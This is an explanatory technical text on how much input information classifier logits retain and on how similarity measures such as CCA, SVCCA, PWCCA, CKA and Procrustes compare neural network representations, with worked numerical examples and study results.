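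Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They guided the model towards images to which a specially designed classifier gives the same 1,000 logits as the original image. They describe each result as one sample from the many images that share those logits. An older guidance method they tested could produce images that a classifier labelled as a tench, a kind of fish, although they did not depict one. Matching the logits is therefore not enough to make an image resemble the original.

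A generator can also fail to use information that is present in the logits. Teterwak and colleagues ran their reconstructions back through the adversarially trained classifier. When the classifier had classified the original photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 54% of the time. The logits always determine the predicted class, so the generator had lost information about that class in the other 46% of cases.

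The same study has some evidence that not everything in the reconstructions comes from the generator. Teterwak and colleagues gave handwritten digits and pictures of clothing from other datasets to a classifier and generator trained only on ImageNet. The reconstructions were much more faithful when the classifier was adversarially trained than when it was trained in the standard way. A generator trained only on ImageNet photographs is unlikely to have supplied the shape of a particular digit by itself.

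Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, offer a way to measure the contribution of a layer. Their decoder assigns a probability to every possible image x given a layer's activations t, which yields a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) − E[−log p(x | t)]

The entropy of the images, H(X), is the same for every layer, so a lower average loss means a higher bound. To separate the logits' contribution from what the decoder learns about images in general, one can train the same kind of decoder without activations and measure how much the loss rises. Nash and colleagues describe this step but did not take it because they only needed to compare layers.

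In small classifiers trained on three image datasets, the bound generally fell from layer to layer. On handwritten digits, however, the ten logits still preserved the slant and style of the writing. The largest fall was between the first two layers, although reconstructions from both looked much like the originals. Fine pixel detail that people hardly notice can account for many bits, so the visual quality of a reconstruction is a poor guide to how many bits the layer retains.

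### Why training for accuracy does not remove irrelevant information

The loss for an image depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck gives every indoor photograph of a cat the logits (5, 1, 0) and every outdoor one (5, 0, 1). The probability of "cat" is 0.976 in both cases, so the loss is the same, but the logits reveal whether the cat was indoors or outdoors. With a thousand classes, the logits of an image can vary in 999 dimensions without changing its loss.

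Training tends to reduce these differences between the wrong logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, so for the indoor cat it is 0.018 for "dog" and 0.007 for "truck", and gradient descent lowers the larger logit faster. But both gradients shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. Complete neural collapse would remove the differences, but Hui and colleagues did not find collapse on new images.

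Softmax removes any offset common to all the logits, so training also does not directly constrain this offset, and the probabilities cannot convey the information in it. Teterwak and colleagues found that in the adversarially trained ResNet the offset changed steadily with the brightness of the image. Adding a constant to the logits before reconstruction changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructed image.

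Removing irrelevant information would require another term in the loss, such as the information bottleneck's penalty on information about the input. For a general-purpose model, it is also unclear what the penalty should remove. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that these models have to support many tasks, including answering follow-up questions. For example, a sphere's colour is irrelevant to whether the sphere is present, but the next question may be about its colour.

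## How similarity measures compare two representations

Similarity measures don't use labels, so they also compare information in a network's activations that is unrelated to the class. The score depends on which differences between the two representations the measure counts.

Each measure below compares two matrices, X and Y, which hold the activations of a chosen layer in each of two networks given the same n images. Each matrix has one row per image and one column per unit. X has p₁ columns and Y has p₂, where p₁ ≤ p₂. Researchers first centre each column by subtracting its mean, so adding a constant to all of a unit's activations makes no difference.

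### Which differences to ignore

Klabunde and colleagues arrange the possible changes to a representation in a hierarchy. The main ones are these:

| Change | Matrix form | What it preserves between images |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | XP, with P a permutation matrix | Distances and angles |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles |
| Uniform scaling | aX, with a > 0 | Angles and ratios of distances |
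| Invertible linear map | XA, with A any invertible matrix | Neither, in general |

Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection. An invertible linear map can do everything in the rows above it and can also stretch some directions more than others. Every measure of hidden layers should ignore the order of the units, which is arbitrary, but researchers disagree about whether it should also ignore uneven stretching.

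Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, argued for ignoring all invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo them. If A multiplies the activations h and the next layer's weights change from W to WA⁻¹, then

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh,

and the rest of the network computes exactly what it did before. A linear probe can adjust in the same way, so the map leaves the linearly decodable information unchanged. The result from Nielsen and colleagues on language models with identical probabilities supports the same choice, because the last hidden layers of two such models can differ by an invertible linear map.

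However, most of these maps could not arise inside an ordinary network. ReLU activations are never negative, but rotating them usually makes some negative, so a ReLU layer could not have produced the rotated version. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear maps compatible with ReLU are those that reorder the units and rescale each one by a positive factor. The paper makes two standard measures stricter by dividing each column by its length and then ignoring only the order of the columns.

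In their 2019 paper on similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale even if the finished network is not. Suppose we use gradient descent to train a linear output on two uncorrelated units, the first with activations ten times as large as the second's, so that XᵀX has diagonal entries 100 and 1, where X is the matrix of activations. If the loss is half the squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in a unit's weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is that unit's diagonal entry. With η = 0.01, the weight on the large unit is correct after one step, while the weight on the small unit still has 37% of its initial error after 100 steps. Dividing the large unit's activations by ten is an invertible linear map, and it would make both weights converge at the same speed.

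Rotating the activations would not change these speeds. For deeper networks, Kornblith and colleagues note that training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also found that the directions in which activations vary most are similar in networks trained from different initialisations, and so are the distances between images, which depend mainly on those directions. It therefore recommends that similarity measures ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not other invertible linear maps. A measure that ignored rotation, reflection and the scale of each individual unit would ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, followed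 by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

### Why wide layers defeat some measures

A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps also fails outright when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. Kornblith and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p to be at least n. If a measure s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, then

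s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for any third representation Z. The measure cannot tell X and Y apart.

The proof is simplest when p = n. Both matrices are then square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y is also invertible, and XA = Y. A similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps therefore treats X and Y as the same representation. When p is larger than n, adding p − n suitable rows to each matrix makes it square and invertible, and the same argument applies. Centring reduces the highest possible rank to n − 1, but any two centred matrices of that rank are still related by an invertible map.

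Some similarity measures don't change when a representation undergoes an invertible linear transformation. If a layer has at least as many units as there are images, and the activation matrices have the highest possible rank, such a measure gives the same score to a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers. Tiny-10's first convolution is wide enough for this to happen on the CIFAR-10 test images. Using more images would avoid the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers have more units than the training set has images. They consider it unnatural for a measure to need more data than was used to train the network.

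Mutual information stays the same under any invertible map, linear or not, so by this measure all the layers of an invertible network such as i-RevNet would be equally similar.

### Linear regression

Let ‖M‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and let Q_X be a matrix whose columns are uncorrelated, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X. One choice is Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), if the inverse exists. Replacing X with Q_X keeps the directions in which the activations vary but discards how much they vary in each.

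The simplest measure predicts each column of X from the columns of Y by least squares, and reports the share of the total variance in X that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

When a fitted matrix B predicts X from Y, applying any invertible linear map to Y doesn't change the score, because B can undo the map. Stretching X can change the score, because columns with more variance contribute more to it. Predicting Y from X can therefore give a different score.

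### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Raghu and colleagues treat each unit as a vector with one entry per image, and a layer as the space that its units' vectors span. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two such spaces. It first finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest correlation, ρ₁. It then repeatedly finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network, until there are p₁ correlations, each between 0 and 1.

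In practice there is no need to search. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which a standard matrix routine (singular value decomposition, or SVD) computes all at once. Two common summaries are the mean and the mean square:

mean CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ

R²_CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ² = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p₁.

Both ignore all invertible linear maps, because they depend only on Q_X and Q_Y.

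Raghu and colleagues give an example of what canonical correlation analysis (CCA) leaves out. Suppose layer A has 50 dimensions and layers B and C have 200 each. Both B and C contain the 50 dimensions of A, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful features in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything useful in B and misses most of what is useful in C.

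Their solution, SVCCA, has three steps:

1. Apply SVD to each representation to find its principal directions, in order of variance.
2. Keep just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the directions kept and report the mean correlation.

Raghu and colleagues took a layer with 512 units from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and kept only its 25 most important directions according to SVCCA. Without retraining, the network was almost as accurate as with the whole layer. So the network needs few of the layer's directions for its own task, but a probe for some other attribute might need the rest.

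*SVCCA* gives two versions of its 99% rule for choosing which directions to keep. The main text refers to variance, which is proportional to the squares of the singular values, but the appendix adds up the singular values themselves. If a layer has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, the first holds 100/101 of the variance, or just over 99%, but only 10/11 of the sum of singular values, or about 91%. SVCCA would keep one direction under the variance rule and both under the sum rule.

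Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced this cutoff with a weighted mean. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had settled. They interpreted the directions that were still changing as noise. Their measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations:

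PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |cᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here xⱼ is the jth column of X, and cᵢ is the ith weighted sum of X's columns from CCA, scaled to length 1. Morcos and colleagues tested the formula on artificial representations that combined shared dimensions with unrelated noise. As the proportion of noise increased, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared part, while PWCCA hardly changed and SVCCA fell in between.

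PWCCA takes its weights only from X, so swapping X and Y changes the result. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. Squaring both the correlations and the dot products in its formula gives exactly the R² for predicting X from Y.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between images instead of matching directions. For each network, it computes how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then checks whether pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

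Linear CKA uses the dot product as its measure of similarity between images. All the dot products for one network form the n × n matrix XXᵀ. Multiplying the corresponding entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding up the results gives

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖YᵀX‖².

The right-hand side compares every unit of one network with every unit of the other, so comparing pairs of images and comparing pairs of units give the same total. For the last hidden layer of two Tiny-10 networks, this replaces two matrices of 100 million entries with one of 4,096. Dividing by the corresponding totals for each network with itself removes the effect of uniform scaling:

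linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating X or Y leaves it unchanged, because rotation preserves dot products.

Other ways of measuring the similarity between two images, called kernels, give other versions of CKA. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where xᵢ and xⱼ now stand for the activations of two images. It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A small σ gives more weight to differences between nearby images. Let K and L be the n × n matrices of kernel values for the two networks, and let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ be the matrix that subtracts means. RBF CKA is then

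tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH) ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between images, so that uniform scaling has no effect. In most of their experiments, the RBF and linear versions gave similar results.

The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which statisticians use to test whether two sets of variables are independent. It does not estimate mutual information, so a CKA of 0.8 does not mean that two layers share 80% of their information. The standard estimate of CKA is also too high when there are few images, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version.

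### Linear CKA as weighted CCA

To see how CKA and CCA are related, write X in terms of its principal directions. Let uᵢ be the pattern of activations across images along the ith principal direction, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance in that direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

R²_CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁

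linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √( Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ² ).

CCA and linear CKA both add up the overlaps between the directions of one representation, X, and those of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while linear CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions involved. Linear regression weights each overlap only by the variance of the direction in X.

Linear CKA gives far more weight to directions with high variance. If activations along one shared direction are ten times as large as along another in both networks, the first direction has 100 times the variance and counts 10,000 times as much towards the score.

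The canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, connects the three measures. It weights each direction by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the variance along that direction and κ is a constant chosen for each network. When κ is zero, every direction has weight 1, as in CCA. When κ is very large, the weights are almost proportional to the variances, and with suitable normalisation the score approaches linear CKA. A large κ for X and zero for Y gives linear regression.

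Weighting by variance can lower the similarity score of two networks that compute the same function, because their variances can differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can push linear CKA towards zero in such a case. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with equal variance. One network contains k copies of the first unit and one of the second, while another contains one copy of the first and k of the second. Each network divides a unit's outgoing weights among its copies, so the two networks' outputs are identical. Linear CKA is then 2k/(k² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. The canonical correlations for the two distinct directions are both 1.

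### Orthogonal Procrustes

Another approach rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the squared form of this orthogonal Procrustes distance:

min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where QᵀQ = I.

The symbol ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If the SVD of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ. After centring, Ding and colleagues divide each matrix by its overall size, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, so the result ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. If the layers have different widths, one can pad the narrower layer with columns of zeros.

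Orthogonal Procrustes ignores the same changes as linear CKA but is less dominated by the largest directions, because it adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while the numerator of linear CKA adds up their squares. The square root of the Procrustes measure is a true distance, so the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Some papers report Procrustes as a similarity instead. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), for example, defines a version that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

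### Nearest neighbours

Some measures compare only which images lie close together. For each image, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each representation and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. The score is the average of this ratio over all images. It depends on k but not on how far apart distant images are.

Some measures compare the order of distances, for instance by checking whether image 1 is closer to image 2 than to image 3 in both networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that each type of measure preserves different relations between inputs, so a rise in one score does not mean two representations have become more alike in every way.

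The table summarises what the main measures ignore. All of them ignore the order of the units.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, X from Y | Yes | Yes | Of Y only |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | Of Y only | Yes | Of Y only |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If σ scales with the distances | No |
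| Orthogonal Procrustes | Yes | After normalisation | No |

### One example, several answers

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Take four images and three patterns of activation, each with mean zero and length 1, and all uncorrelated with one another:

| Image | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| 3 | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| 4 | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Let the first network have two units, X = [10u₁, u₂], so that image 1 has activations (5, 0.5). We compare it with two other networks, one with Y = [10u₁, u₃], which shares the large pattern with X, and one with Y = [10u₃, u₂], which shares the small one.

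For Y = [10u₁, u₃], the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 10 × 10 = 100, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 10,000. Both ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are √(100² + 1²) = √10,001, so linear CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. For Y = [10u₃, u₂], the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 1, so linear CKA is 1/10,001, or 0.0001. In both cases the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5.

| Measure | Y = [10u₁, u₃] | Y = [10u₃, u₂] |
|---|---|---|
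| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear regression, X from Y | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.02 | 1.98 |

Suppose that images 1 and 3 are cats and images 2 and 4 are dogs, so the label follows u₂. A linear probe on X can separate the classes perfectly using the second unit. In [10u₁, u₃], the cats are the images for which both units have the same sign. This is the XOR problem, so a linear probe recovers no information about the label, even though the network's linear CKA with X is almost 1. In [10u₃, u₂], the second unit identifies the cats just as it does in X, but linear CKA with X is almost zero. Mean CCA gives both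 networks the same similarity to X.

If the label followed u₁ instead, linear CKA would rank the networks as the probe does. This is more likely near the end of a network trained on that label, where differences between classes account for much of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten strongly shared directions in the last hidden layers of two Tiny-10 networks, the same as the number of classes. In earlier layers, or for a label the network never learned, the direction that the label follows could easily have little variance.

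### Comparing two sets of logits

A similarity measure should ignore different things in logits than in hidden layers, because each of the C columns in a logit matrix belongs to a fixed class. Measures that ignore the order or rotation of the columns, such as CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes, can therefore miss changes in the predictions.

Linear CKA ignores uniform scaling, but scaling a classifier's logits changes its confidence. For example, doubling the logits 4, 2 and −1 raises the probability of the top class from 0.88 to 0.98. If one network's logits were always twice another's, their linear CKA would be 1, even though the two networks would differ in confidence on almost every image.

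The only change that should make no difference is an offset common to all of an image's logits. Nielsen and colleagues remove it by centring each input's logits, then average the squared difference between the two networks over all inputs:

d² = E‖z̃ − z̃′‖²,

where z̃ and z̃′ are the centred logits. For the logits 4, 2 and −1 and their doubled version, the squared difference is 12.7. For 4, 2, −1 and 5, 3, 0, it is zero.

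If only the predicted classes matter, one can count how often two networks predict different classes. Klabunde and colleagues warn that accuracy limits this disagreement rate. Two networks that are each 89.4% accurate, like the average Tiny-10 network, can disagree on at most 21.2% of images, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

Comparing two networks' logits directly requires both networks to have the same classes. GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, have different vocabularies, so their logit columns do not correspond.

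### Comparing logits with a hidden layer

Similarity measures are still useful for comparing a matrix of logits with a matrix of hidden activations, since only the logit columns have fixed meanings. The results need careful interpretation because a network computes its logits from the last hidden layer by a linear map. For example, if the last hidden layer is [u₁, u₂, 10u₃] and the final layer copies the first two units and ignores the third, the logits are [u₁, u₂].

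| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 |
| Linear regression, logits from hidden layer | 1 |
| Linear regression, hidden layer from logits | 0.02 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 |

Mean CCA divides by the width of the narrower matrix, so it is 1 whenever the hidden layer contains everything in the logits, even if it also contains much more. Predicting the hidden layer from the logits is more informative here. The score of 0.02 means that a linear map can recover 2% of the hidden layer's variance from the logits. This doesn't measure information in bits, and the other 98% of the variance may be irrelevant to the task.

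Subtracting each image's mean logit makes the logit columns add up to zero, so Tiny-10's ten columns span at most nine dimensions. The inverse in the formula for Q_X then does not exist, but one can still compute Q_X by SVD, keep nine columns and average over nine correlations.

Each logit has a fixed meaning, so Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of an ImageNet ResNet with one logit at a time. A single logit gives only one canonical correlation, which is the correlation between the logit and its best linear prediction from the layer. They used the logits for fire truck and four dog breeds, made up of two pairs of similar-looking breeds. The correlation rose earlier in the network for fire truck than for the dogs, and the curves for the two breeds in each pair were nearly the same.

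In a language model whose unembedding matrix W has full column rank, the logits and the last hidden layer span the same space, so all canonical correlations between them are 1 and linear regression predicts each perfectly from the other. Because the hidden width limits the rank of the logits, the condition in Theorem 1 can hold for gpt-oss only with about 2,880 text passages or fewer, even though the model has many more logits.

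Linear CKA between a language model's logits and its last hidden layer can still be below 1. Leaving out the constants, the dot product of two sets of logits is

z · z′ = hᵀ(WᵀW)h′,

so W changes how much each direction of h counts. A direction with large activations but small output weights has a strong influence on CKA when researchers compare hidden layers and a weak one when they compare logits.

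## Comparing layers across networks trained from different initialisations

Two networks that differ only in their initialisation usually end up almost equally accurate. From 2015, several groups tested whether the hidden layers of such networks are also similar. The early studies found little similarity between the middle layers, but in a 2019 study, CKA identified the corresponding layers almost every time. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies used different definitions of a match.

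### From single units to whole layers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet on ImageNet. All four were between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate. The researchers matched each channel in one network with the channel in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most highly with its own. They then allowed more flexible matches by predicting each channel from a weighted sum of all the channels in the other network.

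| Convolutional layer | Channels with no match above 0.5 | Error of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.48 |

A channel without a match in the other network need not carry unique information. One network might use six channels to represent faces and another five, which would leave one channel unmatched. This explanation works well in the first two layers, where a few channels in one network could predict a channel in the other (4.7 on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second). In the last two layers, even a weighted sum of all the channels failed. Its errors were close to those found when a penalty removed nearly all the weights (about 0.5). Li and colleagues could not tell whether these layers really differed or whether the training of the weighted sums had gone wrong. They did not compare the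 logits.

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare whole layers. In two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different initialisations, the first and last layers were similar across the networks, and the middle layers less so. The 25 directions that preserved almost all of a 512-unit layer's accuracy also came from comparing that layer across such a pair of networks, so the directions the two networks shared were nearly enough for the task.

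In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test. They looked for a set of units in each network such that every unit in either set could be reproduced, to within a chosen error, by a weighted sum of the units in the other. Their algorithm starts with all the units, removes any that it cannot reproduce this way, and repeats until it can reproduce all those left. In most convolutional layers very few units remained, and in deep networks almost none did.

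The networks can still overlap a good deal despite this result. If the permitted error is half the length of a unit's activation vector, the weighted sum must account for at least 75% of the vector's squared length. A unit for which it accounts for 60% counts as having no match. Removing that unit also makes the remaining units of the other network harder to reproduce, so one failure can cause others. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or the test was a poor measure of similarity.

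They did find high similarity near the output of some networks, which they attributed to the task. They argued that two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, and that a linear map could not produce similar outputs from dissimilar layers. Consistent with this, the late layers of a less accurate ImageNet network did not match. But the argument does not apply to the null space of the final weights W, where two networks can differ without affecting their outputs.

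### Hidden layers and outputs in the same experiment

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with random labels. The random labels were the same for all five networks, which could only memorise them. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly. They then used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) to compare every layer across the networks, including the softmax outputs.

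The early layers were as similar among networks trained on correct labels as among networks trained on random labels. In the later hidden layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more alike, although they still differed considerably. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels were no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on the correct labels.

On the training images, the networks in each group gave nearly identical softmax outputs, even in the group whose hidden layers had so little in common. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels gave similar outputs. Agreement on training images is weak evidence about the hidden layers, because training directly pushes every network towards the same answers. It is also weak evidence about the logits, because when a network is almost certain of every training label, its probabilities are all close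 to 0 or 1, and even large differences in the logits barely change them.

### The layer-matching test

None of these studies had a way to check whether its measure gave sensible results. Kornblith and colleagues proposed one in 2019. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in initialisation, the layer in the second network most similar to, say, layer 4 of the first should be layer 4. A measure that often matches layers to different ones is probably responding to something other than what the layers have learned.

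"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" trained ten copies of Tiny-10 from different initialisations and compared every hidden layer of each network with every hidden layer of the other nine, using activations on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network has nine layers without the logits, so guessing would identify the corresponding layer in another network 11.1% of the time.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
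|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

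When the nine layers of each of ten networks were matched to those of the other nine networks, linear CKA got about six of the 810 matches wrong. PWCCA did no better than guessing. None of the other cutoffs tried for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers.

Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, probably because it favours wide layers. If two layers have p₁ and p₂ units, with p₁ ≤ p₂, and their activations on n images are unrelated, the mean squared canonical correlation is still about p₂/n. With 50,000 training images, that is 0.33 when the wider layer is Tiny-10's first convolution, which has 16,384 activations per image, but only 0.001 when both are the 64-unit pooled layer. CCA can therefore rate a wide layer as more similar than the correct one because the extra units give more ways to fit the other layer's activations.

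Results for Transformers support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten Transformer encoders to translate from English to German and compared their activations on 75,804 tokens. The encoders' layers all have the same width. Each encoder has twelve sublayers, alternating between attention and feedforward, so guessing the matching sublayer would be right 8.3% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct matches at four points within a sublayer.

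| Measure | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feedforward step | After adding the result to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

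Every measure did far better than guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Linear CKA did better only after the scaling step, which multiplies each unit by its own learned constant. Such scaling does not affect CCA, so its score stayed at 87.8%, while linear CKA's rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The scales the networks learned must therefore have something in common that CCA cannot detect.

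The CIFAR-10 results show that CKA is good at matching layers by depth in convolutional networks, and the Transformer results show that this advantage does not extend to every architecture. Neither result measures how much two corresponding layers share, because a layer can be more similar to its counterpart than to any other layer and still differ from it in most of its directions.

### Why the test left out the logits

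Kornblith and colleagues excluded the logits from the CIFAR-10 test without giving a reason. Matching them may have been too easy. Each logit column stands for the same class in every network, and two copies of Tiny-10 predict the same class for most images, so comparing the columns directly would probably identify the logits.

With CCA, by contrast, network B's logits could at best have tied with B's pooled layer as the match for network A's logits, even if the two networks had learned exactly the same thing. A network computes its logits from its pooled layer by a linear map, so every direction in the logits is also available in the pooled layer. The canonical correlations between A's logits and B's pooled layer are therefore at least as high as those between the two sets of logits.

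### The ten directions that two networks share

A single score does not show which parts of two layers agree. To find out, Kornblith and colleagues took the principal directions of a layer in network A and examined each one in network B. As in the previous section, let XXᵀ and YYᵀ hold the dot products between images in the two networks, and let uᵢ be the pattern of activations across images along A's ith principal direction. Multiplying this pattern by A's own matrix only changes its length:

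XXᵀuᵢ = λᵢuᵢ.

The researchers then computed YYᵀuᵢ. If B has the same pattern with the same variance, the result is again λᵢuᵢ. Otherwise, the result differs in length or direction.

The two networks' matrices had similar effects on the directions with the most variance. In every layer examined, however, there were far fewer such directions than units. In the pooled layer, the networks shared about ten of the 64 directions, roughly the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

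Ten is about what we would expect from the task. The means of ten classes, measured from the overall mean, span at most nine directions, and training pushes every network to separate those means. The final weights W can also use at most ten directions of the pooled layer. Training constrains the other directions much less, so there is little to make two networks fill them in the same way.

But the shared part seems to include more than class labels. In a related set of CIFAR-10 networks, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each class and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all the images together. The networks must therefore also be similar to some extent in how they represent differences between images within a class, for example in which frogs they represent as alike.

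The analysis also does not prove that the remaining directions are unique to each network, because it can miss shared patterns with little variance. Suppose A has a pattern u with variance 1, and B can reproduce u exactly from two directions, one with variance 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1 with u, and the other with variance 1. Multiplying u by YYᵀ then gives a vector about 100 times as long as u, whose cosine with u is only 0.11. The pattern looks absent from B by this test, although a linear probe on B could recover it perfectly. The figure of ten is best taken as the number of high-variance directions that the networks share.

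### Wider networks are more alike

Morcos and colleagues varied the width of a CIFAR-10 network from a quarter to seven times its normal width and trained five networks at each width. The wider the networks, the more similar their hidden layers were. Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA, which approached 1 as the layers widened. Early layers reached this level at smaller widths than later ones. Most networks were more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

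Theories of very wide networks suggest why two wide networks can arrange images in nearly the same way even if no unit in one resembles a unit in the other. In the limit of infinite width, each unit behaves like an independent draw from one random distribution of possible units. The dot product between two images' activations, divided by the number of units, is then an average over these draws. With p units, its variation from one network to the next shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√p.

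Wider networks were also more accurate. Across widths, the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the similarity of networks on training data might predict their accuracy on new data. Since width changed both quantities, the correlation does not show that similarity would predict accuracy among networks of equal width.

Differences in initialisation can matter less than differences in training settings. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with various learning rates and compared their eighth layers, the networks formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. Many networks in different clusters were about equally accurate.

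### The effect of the training data

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar across the two groups, but the later layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so the architecture alone cannot explain why the early layers were similar.

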